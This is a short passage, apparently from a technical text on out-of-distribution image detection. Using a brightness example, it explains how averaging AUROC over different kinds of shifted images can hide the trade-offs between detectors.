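A detector can also do better on one kind of OOD image by doing worse on another. Suppose a detector measures brightness, and one set of OOD images is on average one standard deviation brighter than ID images, while another is one standard deviation darker. If the detector flags bright images, its AUROC is 76% on the brighter set and 24% on the darker one. If it flags unusual brightness in either direction, it gets 64% on both. The first detector is better for a camera that tends to overexpose its pictures, and the second is better if nobody knows which fault to expect. Averaging over the two sets would give the first detector 50%, the same as chance, and the second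 64%, which would hide the first detector's advantage for that camera.
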